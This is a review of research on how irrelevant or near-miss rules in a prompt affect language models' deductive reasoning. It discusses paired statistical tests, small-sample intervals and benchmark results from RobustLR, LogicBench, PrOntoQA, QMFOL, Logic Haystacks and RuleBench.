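With the distractors added, the model got 44 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them, and got 4 right that it had missed. The two averages would have been the same if it had lost 60 answers and gained 20, but that would suggest a much more erratic model. The tester can also use the table to find the 44 lost answers and read them.

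The standard check is McNemar's test, which excludes the 152 questions where the two versions agree. If distractors made no difference, each of the 48 changed answers would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as 44 to 4 would then occur less than twice in a billion tries.

That comparison still includes the effect of length. To measure the 17-point drop, the tester has to compare the filler version with the distractor version, where the model must have lost 34 more correct answers than it gained. Suppose it lost 38 and gained 4. The 95% margin on the 17 points is then about 6 points either way. Calculated from the averages alone, the margin would be about 8 points, because an unpaired comparison has to allow for one version having drawn harder questions.

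*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired calculation typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one (the median ratio of unpaired to paired was 2.15). The same arithmetic applies to one model tested under two conditions.

Pairing doesn't remove all the noise, though. Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a model can answer the same question differently on a second run, and that this usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Some of the 44 losses might therefore have happened without distractors. Running the gold-only version twice shows how many answers change when the prompt stays the same, and averaging over several runs reduces this noise. In Wang's example of a 164-question coding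 test, two models have to differ by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison can tell them apart. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### When the test is small

Suppose a model gets 20 out of 20 right with distractors. The usual error bar for an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. With $\hat p = 1$ the square root is zero, so the formula gives 100% with no uncertainty at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use this failure to argue against the formula for small tests, and they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is:

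$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a perfect score, the lower end simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$. For 20 out of 20 this is $20/23.84 \approx 0.84$, so the score is compatible with a true rate of about 84%. A model that is right 84% of the time will get 20 in a row right about 3% of the time. With 200 out of 200, the lower end rises to 98%.

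Small tests also make it hard to compare results with and without distractors. If distractors cause losses and no gains in a 20-question test, it takes at least six losses, a drop of 30 points, to reach the usual 5% threshold in McNemar's test. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed items under one prompt and 18 under another. That improvement consists of four gains and one loss, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 38% of the time.

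### The model that always says "True"

These statistical precautions don't help if a model can answer the questions correctly without reasoning. If the correct answer to every question is "True", a model that always says "True" scores 100% with and without distractors and looks perfectly robust. The distractor test by Islam and colleagues has this weakness, and they acknowledge that balanced answers are needed.

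If half the answers are "True" and half are "False", a model that always gives the same answer scores only 50%. But its score still doesn't fall when distractors are added, so a small drop means little unless a model's gold-only score is well above 50%. The answers also have to be balanced at every number of distractors. If questions with many rules more often have the answer "False", a model can learn to count rules instead of applying them.

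Balance doesn't catch a model that ignores anything added to the input, like the one that always told Ana "zero". To catch it, the tester can pair an addition that should leave the answer alone (the lounge rule) with one that should change it (the January-sale rule), and give credit only when the model handles both correctly. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* similarly pairs each flawed item with a valid twin. In one set, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 18 of the 20 flawed items and none of the 20 valid ones, which a model that gave every item the same answer could not do.

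### RobustLR: small edits and equivalent rewrites

*ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022), an early benchmark, combined both kinds of question. It started from small sets of facts and rules, each with a statement to judge as "True", "False" or "Unknown". In one example, the fact is that Charlie is tall, the rule is that Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, and the statement that Erin is kind is therefore "True".

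The *contrast* questions contain a minimal edit to a rule that the proof needs. If the rule becomes "Erin is kind if Charlie is tall *and* round", the answer changes to "Unknown", because nothing shows that Charlie is round. If the rule has *or* instead of *and*, the answer stays "True". Other edits add the missing fact or its negation, or negate the rule's conclusion.

The *equivalence* questions rewrite rules without changing what they mean, so the answer must stay the same. There are three rewrites:

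- "If p then q" becomes "if not q then not p".
- "If p then q" and "if p then r" become "if p then q and r".
- "If p then q" and "if r then q" become "if p or r then q".

Sanyal and colleagues trained four models on 50,000 examples of such reasoning and also tested GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt. They scored everything by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines, for each label, how often the model is right when it uses the label and how many of the label's cases it finds. For the contrast questions, they computed it over an original problem together with all its edited versions. These are the results for models trained on "and", "or" and "not":

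| | Ordinary test questions | Contrast | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.76 or 0.89 |
| T5-Large | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| T5-3B | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3 | not tested | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| People | not tested | 0.88 | 0.91 |

(The paper prints two different equivalence averages for RoBERTa-Large. The human scores come from three computer science students, who judged 30 problems of each type.)

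T5-Large would have seemed almost as good as people if it had been tested only on the rewrites. The contrast questions show that it often missed changes that should have altered its answer. On the edits that add an "and" condition, T5-Large scored 0.37, RoBERTa-Large 0.44 and people 0.87. T5-Large did worse than a program that always said "Unknown", which would score about 0.42 because four of the seven versions of each such problem have that answer.

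Sanyal and colleagues also removed the facts and rules that the proof didn't need. Scores on the contrast questions generally rose or stayed about the same. This fits with distraction, but no version replaced the removed text with filler, so the shorter input could also have helped. The models tested, RoBERTa and T5, are now of historical interest only. They are much smaller than today's leading models and were trained specifically for this task.

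### Noise and negated premises in LogicBench

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) applied the same two ideas to general-purpose models in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They took 520 yes/no questions from LogicBench, a set of short everyday texts that each require one of nine inference rules, and altered the texts in two ways.

The first alteration added irrelevant sentences at the start, which didn't change the correct answer. These were sentences from Wikipedia, logic-like statements from another reasoning test, such as "All dresses are clothes", or tautologies, such as "True is not false". The second alteration negated a premise so that it contradicted common sense, for example by making all men immortal, and this reversed the correct answer. Applying the alterations separately and together gave seven altered versions of the data.

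Seven models from 2024 then answered in two main ways. In informal reasoning, the model worked in ordinary language, with or without written steps. In formal reasoning, it translated the text into logical formulas and a theorem prover worked out the answer. If the prover couldn't read the formulas, the system picked an answer at random. GPT-4o-mini had some of the best results:

| Change to the text | Written steps | Formal translation |
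|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 80% | 82% |
| Logic-like sentences | 81% | 73% |
| Tautologies | 82% | 79% |
| Negated premise, no added sentences | 68% | 64% |

Averaged over the seven models, informal reasoning stayed at 73% to 74% whatever the noise, while formal reasoning lost 4 to 11 points. Distractors don't affect how a theorem prover reasons, so the errors must come from the translation. With logic-like noise, the prover could parse only 74% of GPT-4o-mini's translations, and 80% of those gave the right answer. With random answers for the rest, the expected total is about 72%, close to the 73% in the table. The Wikipedia sentences serve as a rough filler control. GPT-4o-mini lost 2 points with them and 11 with the logic-like sentences, so the kind of text mattered, although Hoppe and colleagues didn't match the lengths exactly.

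The negated premises lowered average accuracy by 12 to 13 points for every method. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the models may fail to override prior knowledge, or may have memorised answers. Part of the drop could also come from a change in the balance of answers. In the original data, 340 of the 520 correct answers are "No", so always answering "No" scores 65%. The negated set has only 160 questions, with balanced answers, so always answering "No" scores 50%. Reasoning in written steps averaged 74% on the original questions and 62% on the negated ones, which is 9 and 12 points above those baselines. Comparing the same 160 questions before and after negation, with balanced answers both times, would show how much of the drop the negation caused.

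The steady scores under noise also need careful interpretation. A model that tends to answer "No" would still do so when a sentence about dresses was added. Hoppe and colleagues also told the models in the prompt that parts of the text might be irrelevant, and two of the prompt's three worked examples contained distractions. Because they drew the noise at random from unrelated sources, it included distractors like the meal-voucher rule but hardly any like the rule on domestic flights.

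## How do irrelevant rules affect a chain of deductions?

Irrelevant rules do little harm to a chain of deductions when they share no terms with it. When they resemble the needed rules, they can lower a model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the strongest models tested in 2026 lost less than two. The effect also depends on the correct answer. A model can show that a conclusion follows by finding one chain of rules, but it has to consider every rule, including the distractors, to be sure that no conclusion follows.

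### Why PrOntoQA has distractors

RuleTaker, the test by Clark and colleagues that includes the question about Bob, and its successor ProofWriter, by Tafjord and colleagues, already mixed needed and unneeded rules. According to a comparison of benchmarks in *QMFOL*, both varied proof depth from zero to five hops but not the number of unneeded rules. Their scores therefore don't measure how much harm those rules did.

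Saparov and He added distractors to their test, PrOntoQA, for a different reason. Without them, a model could get the answers right without reasoning. Take a problem of this kind:

> Every cat is a carnivore. Every carnivore is a mammal. Every mammal is a vertebrate. Sally is a cat. True or false: Sally is a vertebrate.

A model can predict the label without working through the proper three-hop derivation. The program that generates these problems puts exactly one rule about being a vertebrate in each one, so the model only has to find that rule and check whether it contains "not". InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, predicted the labels almost perfectly when the problems had no distractors.

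The remedy was to insert a sentence such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate" at a random position. Two rules about vertebrates then have opposite conclusions, and the chain that starts from "cat" shows which rule applies to Sally.

A model could still use a subtler shortcut. Insects appear nowhere else in the problem, so it could discard any rule about a kind of animal that no other sentence mentions. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Steamroller Problems*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro on a hard version of PrOntoQA, with distractors and rules that are false in the real world. Correct reasoning had only a low correlation with correct answers in all three models, which are now long out of date.

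### Chains of 128 steps and 128 unrelated rules

The most direct test of unrelated rules is *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, from November 2026. Islam and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models (ones anyone can download), with up to 27 billion parameters, in three phases. All the terms in the rules are random strings, and the model has to answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

In the first phase, the model needs every rule. The chain has between 1 and 128 steps, and the question is whether its last term is true. In the second phase, the chain always has four steps, with between 1 and 128 unrelated rules mixed in. The third phase has a five-step chain, unrelated rules, and a statement that X2 is false, although the chain makes X2 true. Islam and colleagues count "Indeterminate" as the correct answer there. The question asks about X5, so they contradict the middle of the chain to keep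 a model from finding the contradiction by matching words with the question.

Every chain length and every number of distractors had 20 prompts. The third phase had 40, half with the contradiction before the chain and half with it after. These are the results for nine of the models, with the largest number of distractors each one faced in brackets:

| Model | Type | 128-step chain | Four-step chain with distractors | Contradiction |
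|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 100% (128) | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 100% (128) | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 80% (128) | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 90% (32) | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Reasoning | 100% | 100% (128) | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Reasoning | 100% | 100% (128) | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Reasoning | 85% | 65% (64) | 52.5% |
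| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 70% | 80% (128) | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Reasoning | 95% | 80% (128) | 67.5% |

(The instruction-tuned models had room for only 128 tokens of output, so they answered more or less directly. The reasoning models could write several thousand.)

With up to 32 distractors, every model except Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 95%. DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% with 64 distractors. Five more models dropped below 95% with 128 distractors, three of them to 80%. The remaining nine stayed at or above 95% throughout.

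In the contradiction phase, all seven instruction-tuned models scored about zero. The two largest gave the expected answer only once in 640 prompts, 320 for each model. The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The position of the contradiction affected some of them considerably, but not in a consistent direction. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered "Indeterminate" 90% of the time when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first, while DeepSeek-R1 14B did better when the contradiction came first.

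Islam and colleagues conclude that contradictions are models' main weakness and that irrelevant rules do only gradual harm, which varies by model. The conclusion about irrelevant rules warrants caution for several reasons.

### How much do 20 prompts show?

A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%. Islam and colleagues report these intervals, but they also give each model a "breaking point", the first number of distractors at which it scores below 95%, and they stopped testing 14 of the 16 models there. Two mistakes in 20 prompts are enough to put a model below 95%. A model that is right 97% of the time at every distractor count has about a one in eight chance of making two or more mistakes in a set of 20. Over eight sets, it has a 64% chance of being given a breaking point even though the distractors don't affect it. Llama's breaking point at 32 distractors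 could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 14B got seven of its 20 prompts wrong at 64 distractors (one because it gave no readable answer), which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The first phase also serves as a length control for the second, because a prompt with 128 needed rules is about as long as one with four needed rules and 128 distractors. Phi-4-mini got all 20 right in the first case and 16 in the second. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored at least 95% on 64-step chains but 65% on a four-step chain with 64 distractors. So these two models seem to have trouble with picking out the chain rather than with the amount of text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did worse on the 128-step chain than on the short chain with distractors, presumably because 128 steps gave it so many chances to make a mistake.

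### When every correct answer is "True"

The correct answer in the first two phases is always "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score 100% in both and 0% in the third. Four of the instruction-tuned models (Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, Gemma 4 12B and Mistral 7B) come very close to this pattern.

Islam and colleagues suggest that such models follow the chain and ignore the contradiction, which would produce the same scores. Applying strict classical logic would also produce them, since contradictory premises still entail that X5 is true. The results don't show which explanation is correct. The other three instruction-tuned models got some of the distractor prompts wrong, so they don't say "True" every time.

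The reasoning models provide better evidence. gpt-oss-20B made no mistakes on its valid prompts with 128 distractors, and it switched to "Indeterminate" for nearly three quarters of the contradictions. Its answers depend on the premises, so giving a constant answer cannot explain its results.

Even so, a model might not need to follow the chain. The question always asks about the term at the end, so the model could answer "True" whenever that term is the conclusion of some rule. This is much the same shortcut as the one in PrOntoQA, and the distractors don't block it because they use separate terms. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, acknowledge a similar shortcut in their test, which lists comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in random order and asks about the two people at the ends of the line. If Amy is at one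 end and in front of anyone, she must be at the front.

Removing one link from the chain in half of the prompts would deal with both problems. "True" would then be wrong half the time, even though the final term would usually still be the conclusion of a rule. Sainath's *When Long Contexts Break Logic* uses a related control, a second prompt that has the same format and length as the first but leaves out the evidence. The answers to that prompt show how far the model leans towards "yes" or "no" without any evidence.

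Islam and colleagues acknowledge most of their test's limits. They call for varied prompts and warn that accuracy isn't strictly comparable across phases because the chain lengths and correct answers differ. They tested no frontier models, ran each prompt only once at temperature zero, and don't claim that results on meaningless strings carry over to ordinary language. They also found two prompts in the third phase where a distractor accidentally shared a term with the chain.

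The finding of modest harm is therefore plausible for unrelated rules when the answer is "True", but we can infer little from it about D2, the near miss about domestic flights.

### Distractors made from the needed rules

*QMFOL* tests something closer to D2. Each problem starts as a chain of 5 to 20 rules, and the program adds 5 to 20 extra conditions ("and") or alternative conclusions ("or") to the chain. A language model then turns the formulas into sentences about food, animals, university students or numbers, and a theorem prover checks that the translation hasn't changed the correct answer.

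The distractors share terms with the chain. Some are copies of a needed rule with one predicate replaced. Others take one predicate from the chain and link it to between one and four new ones, which can produce dead ends like the lounge rule. (The paper defines a distractor as a rule that leaves the verdict on *any* conclusion unchanged. Taken literally, that excludes every rule that adds information, because the rule itself becomes provable once it is in the input. What a test needs is that the verdict on the conclusion in question stays the same.)

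The design also avoids the problem with constant answers. A third of the problems are true, a third false and a third unknown, and the program shuffles the premises. Each distractor count has 576 problems, built on the same underlying set. Accuracy fell for all eight models:

| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 62.0% | 50.4% | 26.4 |
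| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7% | 73.1% | 66.2% | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 0.9 |

Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points of accuracy with 20 of these distractors, going from 16 wrong answers to 70. In the earlier test, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B made no mistakes with 128 unrelated distractors. The chains in *QMFOL* are longer and more complicated, but the larger model solved 97% of them when it had only the needed rules.

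At the other end, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from two errors to seven, which is too few to draw much of a conclusion from. These results are from early 2026, and several stronger models have come out since.

To test whether length alone lowers accuracy, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B, the most distractible model, the distractor-free problems with 600 tokens of filler text attached. Twenty distractors add about the same number of tokens. The model scored 75.7%, against 76.7% without the filler and 50.4% with the distractors, so length accounts for about 1 of the 26 points lost. However, the filler sat in a single block, while the distractors were scattered among the premises and pushed the needed rules further apart. Placing the filler between the rules would show whether that separation matters.

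One of Qwen3-32B's errors shows that distractors can do harm without appearing in the answer. The model had to judge the conclusion that no food served hot is sour. One premise was that perishable food served hot is not sour, and other premises implied that all the food was perishable. The model answered correctly with no distractors, but with 15 it failed to work out that all the food was perishable, considered the case of non-perishable food, and answered "Unknown".

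Some answers changed from wrong to right when distractors were added, and *QMFOL* suggests that distractors can stimulate deeper thinking. Chance is a simpler explanation for at least some of these changes, since several of the models ran at temperature 1. In an extreme case, Jiang and Zhai added comparisons about unrelated people to their ordering problems, and 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong while 14.6% went from wrong to right, so its average accuracy barely changed. Their models also sampled with the usual randomness, and their problems used comparisons rather than if-then rules.

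### Why "True" is the easy answer

*QMFOL* also shows how misleading a test with only "True" answers can be. On the problems where "True" was correct, five of the eight models scored 98% or more, averaged over all distractor counts:

| Model | Correct when the answer is "True" | "False" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99% | 94% | 99% |
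| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 99% | 90% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98% | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 68% | 75% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 9.4 points when distractors were added, and most of that loss must come from the two thirds of the problems outside the "True" group. The model made only about 19 mistakes on all the "True" problems together. Even if all of them had occurred at 20 distractors, they would account for only 3.3 points. On a benchmark with only "True" problems, the model would have looked almost unaffected by distractors.

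Irrelevant rules should create more work when the answer is "Unknown" than when it is "True". To answer "True", a model can stop as soon as it finds one chain that works. To answer "Unknown", it has to check every rule to make sure that no chain works. Suppose Ana asks whether she may check a surfboard. If one of the rules allows it, a reader can stop at that rule. If none does, the reader has to go through the voucher rule, the lounge rule and all the others before concluding that the answer is "Unknown". A test like the one by Islam and colleagues leaves out "Unknown" questions, where irrelevant rules create the most work.

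*QMFOL* explains the low scores on "False" problems in a similar way. Models tend to reason forwards from the premises, and when they reach neither the conclusion nor a contradiction, they often answer "Unknown". GPT-5.4 without reasoning gave this answer on 88% of the "False" problems, so a model's default answer isn't always "True".

### Two thousand similar sentences

Twenty distractors is still few for a system that may retrieve a hundred rules. In *Logic Haystacks*, Sileo (2025) used up to 2,048 sentences, or about 25,000 tokens. The sentences describe a group of people and include plain facts, either-or statements and some conditional rules, so the experiment only partly tests the effect of rules.

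The model receives a numbered list of sentences and a hypothesis that the list contradicts, and has to give the numbers of the sentences that contradict it. In the paper's simplest example, the list says that everyone who is happy is rich, that Mary is happy and that Nina is rich. The hypothesis is that Mary is not rich. The first two sentences together contradict the hypothesis, and the third is a distractor.

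Making thousands of similar sentences without accidental contradictions is difficult, so Sileo started with sets of 32 and merged them in pairs. Whenever a theorem prover found a contradiction in the merged set, the program deleted one of the sentences that caused it and tried again. It then removed the sentences of the intended evidence one at a time and kept only problems where the contradiction disappeared every time. The correct list of numbers is therefore unique, which avoids the problem of ProofWriter's many alternative proofs.

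The models tested were Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and members of the Llama 3 family, all from 2024. All of them could almost always find a single planted sentence in at least 32,000 tokens of ordinary text. When the distractors were similar sentences, performance was already deteriorating at 128 sentences. When two sentences were needed, no model scored above 20% with 1,024 sentences in the list.

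For comparison, Sileo replaced the distractors with unrelated sentences from Paul Graham's essays. Even when the models had to find only one sentence, they did far better when it was surrounded by essay sentences than by sentences similar to it. Long-context tests that use essays as padding therefore overestimate how much relevant-looking material a model can handle.

The scoring is fairly strict. It divides the number of sentences that appear in both the model's list and the correct one by the number that appear in either. In one case, the hypothesis was that Donald is Michael's sibling. The evidence was that Michael enjoys trail running, and that Michael either is Donald's sibling or enjoys trail running, but not both. Gemini 1.5 Flash listed the first piece of evidence and an essay sentence about teaching students to write, so it scored one third. Models also had to answer with only line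 numbers, without explanation. GPT-4o-mini once answered line 12 instead of line 13, which could be a copying error rather than a logical one.

In the paper's early experiments, letting the models reason in writing didn't change the results much. That may not hold for today's reasoning models, whose training depends on long written reasoning, so the 20% figure should be read as a result for the older models tested. The gap between similar sentences and essay text is more likely to hold, since it agrees with the filler control in *QMFOL*.

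### The order of the rules

The order of the rules can greatly affect how much work it takes to reach a conclusion, even though it doesn't affect which conclusions follow. Suppose a reader goes through the rules from top to bottom, applies each one whose conditions are met, and starts again from the top until the answer appears. A four-step chain takes one pass if its rules are listed in the order of the proof, and four if they are listed in reverse, because each pass then adds only one conclusion. In random order, it takes 2.5 passes on average.

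Distractors multiply this cost, because the reader has to go past them on every pass:

| | Proof order | Random order (average) | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four needed rules only | 4 rules read | 10 | 16 |
| With 128 distractors | 132 rules read | 330 | 528 |

Language models don't work through rules quite like this, but most process text from left to right, so a model reading a rule can connect it only with earlier text. It can connect the rule with later text only once it reaches that text or when it writes out its reasoning.

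Saparov and He (2022) found that InstructGPT did better on five-hop problems when the rules came in proof order than when they came in reverse, which reduced its accuracy to chance. According to *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2024) then demonstrated such order effects in both deductive and mathematical reasoning. The 2026 paper varies the order of rules in problems that contain distractor chains, and finds that a model can reason successfully while its internal representations still depend on the order.

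The order of statements can also affect newer models' answers. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asked four models whether sets of logical statements could all be true together. It compared the order in which a program had generated the statements with a random order, and found a significant difference for every type of problem. Shuffling helped on one type, probably because it broke up runs of linked statements that looked like a promising line of argument but led nowhere. Keeping related rules together is therefore useful when they form the needed chain, but can make answers worse when they only appear to.

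Reshuffling the premises changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points in Jiang and Zhai's tests of GPT models. Their premises were already in random order, and two random orders should produce about the same average accuracy however strongly order affects a model. The comparison therefore can't detect an advantage for proof order or show that order no longer matters.

Rule order may also help explain why small models found 128-step chains so easy. In the examples that Islam and colleagues print, the rules stand in proof order, and each begins with the term that ended the last one, so a model can reach the end by reading straight down the list. Stronger models fail on much shorter deductions when the input is less orderly. Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, tested eight reasoning models from five frontier families on problems written in Prolog,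 a programming language based on rules. As the proofs got deeper, every model eventually did no better than chance. The hardest problems were only 22 steps deep but took up 62,000 tokens. A single chain of 22 rules would fill a tiny fraction of that, so the rest must come from a widely branching proof, rules the proof doesn't need, or both.

Retrieved rules are rarely in proof order, because a retriever sorts them by how well they match the question. In the duck problem from RuleWorld, the last rule of the chain infers muddy livers from eternal souls. A word-matching search would tend to put that rule near the top of the list and the middle two below dozens of distractors. The imagined reader would derive the eternal souls only near the end of the first pass and would have to go through the whole list again to find the rule that uses them.

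## At which step does the reasoning go wrong?

A distractor can lead a model to pick the wrong rule, apply the right rule incorrectly, or draw conclusions that are true but useless. The final answer often doesn't show which of these happened. Tests of the intermediate steps suggest that when conditions are long or the chain has many steps, models make more mistakes in choosing what to use than in the calculation itself.

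### The parts of one inference step

Suppose a model has already applied G1 and knows that Ana is a priority member. The second hop then has five parts:

1. **Find a candidate rule.** Both G2 (two free bags abroad) and D2 (one free bag on domestic flights) say something about priority members' luggage.
2. **Bind the variables.** The "priority member" in the rule is Ana.
3. **Check the conditions.** Ana is flying abroad, so G2 passes and D2 fails.
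4. **Draw the conclusion.** Ana checks two bags free.
5. **Choose what to do next.** She has two bags, so the model can stop and report a fee of zero.

D2 causes an error in the third part if the model overlooks "domestically". D3, the lounge rule, correctly passes the first four parts because Ana may use the lounge. The only harm it can do is in the fifth part, where the model may waste effort on reasoning that never leads back to luggage.

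A wrong conclusion also changes which rules look useful later. Once the model concludes that only one bag is free, it needs a price for the other, so it uses D4 (the withdrawn charge) and answers "40 dollars". The number came from D4, but the model needed a price only because of its earlier mistake on D2, and every step after that mistake was reasonable.

Small losses per step add up in the same way. If distractors lower the chance of getting a step right from 98% to 94%, the chance of getting four steps in a row right falls from 92% to 78%, assuming the steps are independent and the model never corrects its mistakes.

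### RuleBench: one rule that applies and up to 30 that don't

Sun and colleagues tested the choice of rule with RuleBench, a benchmark they made from six existing question sets, with one gold rule per question. In the family-relations questions, for example, the model reads a short story about relatives and has to identify how two of them are related. The gold rule states the whole chain of relations between them, which can have up to ten links.

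Seven models from 2023 and 2024 answered with no rule, with the gold rule alone, and with either two or 30 random noise rules added to it. The gold rule usually helped a lot, even among noise rules. When GPT-4o sorted harmful texts into six categories, it got 47% right with no rule, 99% with the gold rule alone, and 95% with either two or 30 noise rules added. GPT-3.5-turbo got 99% right with two noise rules but only 81% with 30.

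These are the averages over all seven models. The two pairs of columns come from separate experiments whose scores don't quite match, so only the numbers within a pair are comparable:

| Task | Gold rule alone | 2 noise rules added | 2 noise rules added | 30 noise rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations | 75% | 49% | 45% | 37% |
| Harmful texts | 92% | 84% | 89% | 83% |
| Crimes under Chinese law | 92% | 91% | 91% | 87% |
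| Everyday inferences | 96% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Science | no figures | no figures | 74% | 77% |
| Theorems | no figures | no figures | 49% | 50% |

Family relations stand out because all the family rules have the same form (A has a sister B, B has a father C, and so on). Sun and colleagues drew the noise rules at random, but even a random family rule closely resembles the correct one. A rule about insider trading is much harder to confuse with a rule about racist language.

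On some tasks, models did better with 30 noise rules than with two. GPT-4o rose from 71% to 93% on the science questions, but that gain is probably only nine questions, because the scores there are all multiples of 1/42. Its rise from 79% to 95% on everyday inferences is harder to attribute to a small sample, and Sun and colleagues don't explain it.

### Telling the two errors apart

Sun and colleagues separated triggering errors from execution errors by telling the models to name a rule first and then reason with it, with two noise rules present. They counted a wrong answer as a triggering error if the model had named a noise rule, and as an execution error if it had named the gold rule.

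The typical error depended on the task. Triggering errors were typical on family relations and Chinese crimes, where the conditions are long, while execution errors were typical on harmful texts and everyday inferences, where the conditions are easy to recognise. The published chart shows the shares of the two errors as bars without numbers.

The second half of that result probably doesn't apply to ordinary rules. For this analysis, Sun and colleagues replaced the rules' conclusions with random wrong ones so that a model couldn't answer from general knowledge. A model that picked the right rule then had to state a conclusion that conflicted with general knowledge, such as that a racist text belongs under "Misinformation Harms". Some of the execution errors may just be refusals to state the wrong conclusion.

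The two errors are also harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. In one printed example of an execution error, the question is what Susan is to Jennifer, and the gold rule is the third in the list, with the invented conclusion "daughter". The model's output named the third rule, but it traced the family from Jennifer only as far as Susan's brother Paul and concluded that Paul was Jennifer's daughter-in-law. "Daughter-in-law" is the conclusion of the second rule, which is a distractor. The error counts as execution because the output named the right rule, even though the model bound the wrong person and apparently took its conclusion from the wrong rule.

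Checking a rule's conditions isn't trivial for people either. In the example that introduces the benchmark, James has a sister, Dolores, who has a daughter, Lynn, and the gold rule is meant to show that James is Lynn's uncle. As printed, the rule requires A to have a *brother* B, but A is James and B is Dolores, so the rule doesn't apply if read literally.

### Why written reasoning didn't help

In most cases, written reasoning did not reduce triggering errors, even though it could let the model check the conditions one by one. Sun and colleagues compared prompts with two worked examples that included written reasoning to prompts with two that did not. The result was the same whether the model had only the gold rule or two noise rules as well.

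Their explanation is that ordinary step-by-step reasoning goes directly from the question to an answer, while choosing a rule means trying several and rejecting most of them. This is plausible, and it fits the *QMFOL* results, where distractors reduced DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy far less with reasoning than without it. A model trained to reason at length can try a rule and abandon it. The RuleBench models had no such training, and two short examples were unlikely to teach them to do this.

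### Rules with invented conclusions

The same trick of replacing conclusions gives a stricter test of whether models use the rules at all. With true conclusions, a model that ignores the rules can often work out from the story that Susan is Jennifer's sister. With invented ones, the answer that counts as correct is available only from the gold rule. The results on family relations were:

| Model | True conclusion, gold rule alone | True, 2 noise rules added | Invented conclusion, gold rule alone | Invented, 2 noise rules added |
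|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 65.5% | 37.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 82.7% | 63.5% | 78.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 95.5% | 63.8% | 98.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2% | 40.2% | 39.5% | 6.5% |

The effect of noise is clearest in GPT-3.5-turbo. Given only the gold rule, it followed absurd rules as readily as true ones, so unwillingness to follow absurd rules doesn't explain its later errors. When two noise rules were added, its accuracy fell 55 points on absurd rules and 32 on true ones. The difference suggests that when the model failed to find a true rule, it sometimes reached the right answer from general knowledge. Accuracy on true rules can therefore overstate how well a model picks rules.

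GPT-4o's fall to 5.5% is more striking but harder to interpret. It already rejected most of the invented conclusions when it was given only one rule. The noise rules also had invented conclusions, and a model given three absurd rules may ignore them all and answer from the story.

On the harmful texts, the extra rules had the opposite effect. GPT-4o followed the invented rule 8% of the time when it stood alone and 68% of the time when two noise rules were present, and GPT-4-turbo went from 13% to 78%. Perhaps the models treat a single mislabelled rule as a mistake but three as a deliberate relabelling. How readily a model follows a rule depends on the other rules around it, so a test that changes the number of rules also changes how readily the model follows them.

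### GSM-DC: distractors in a graph

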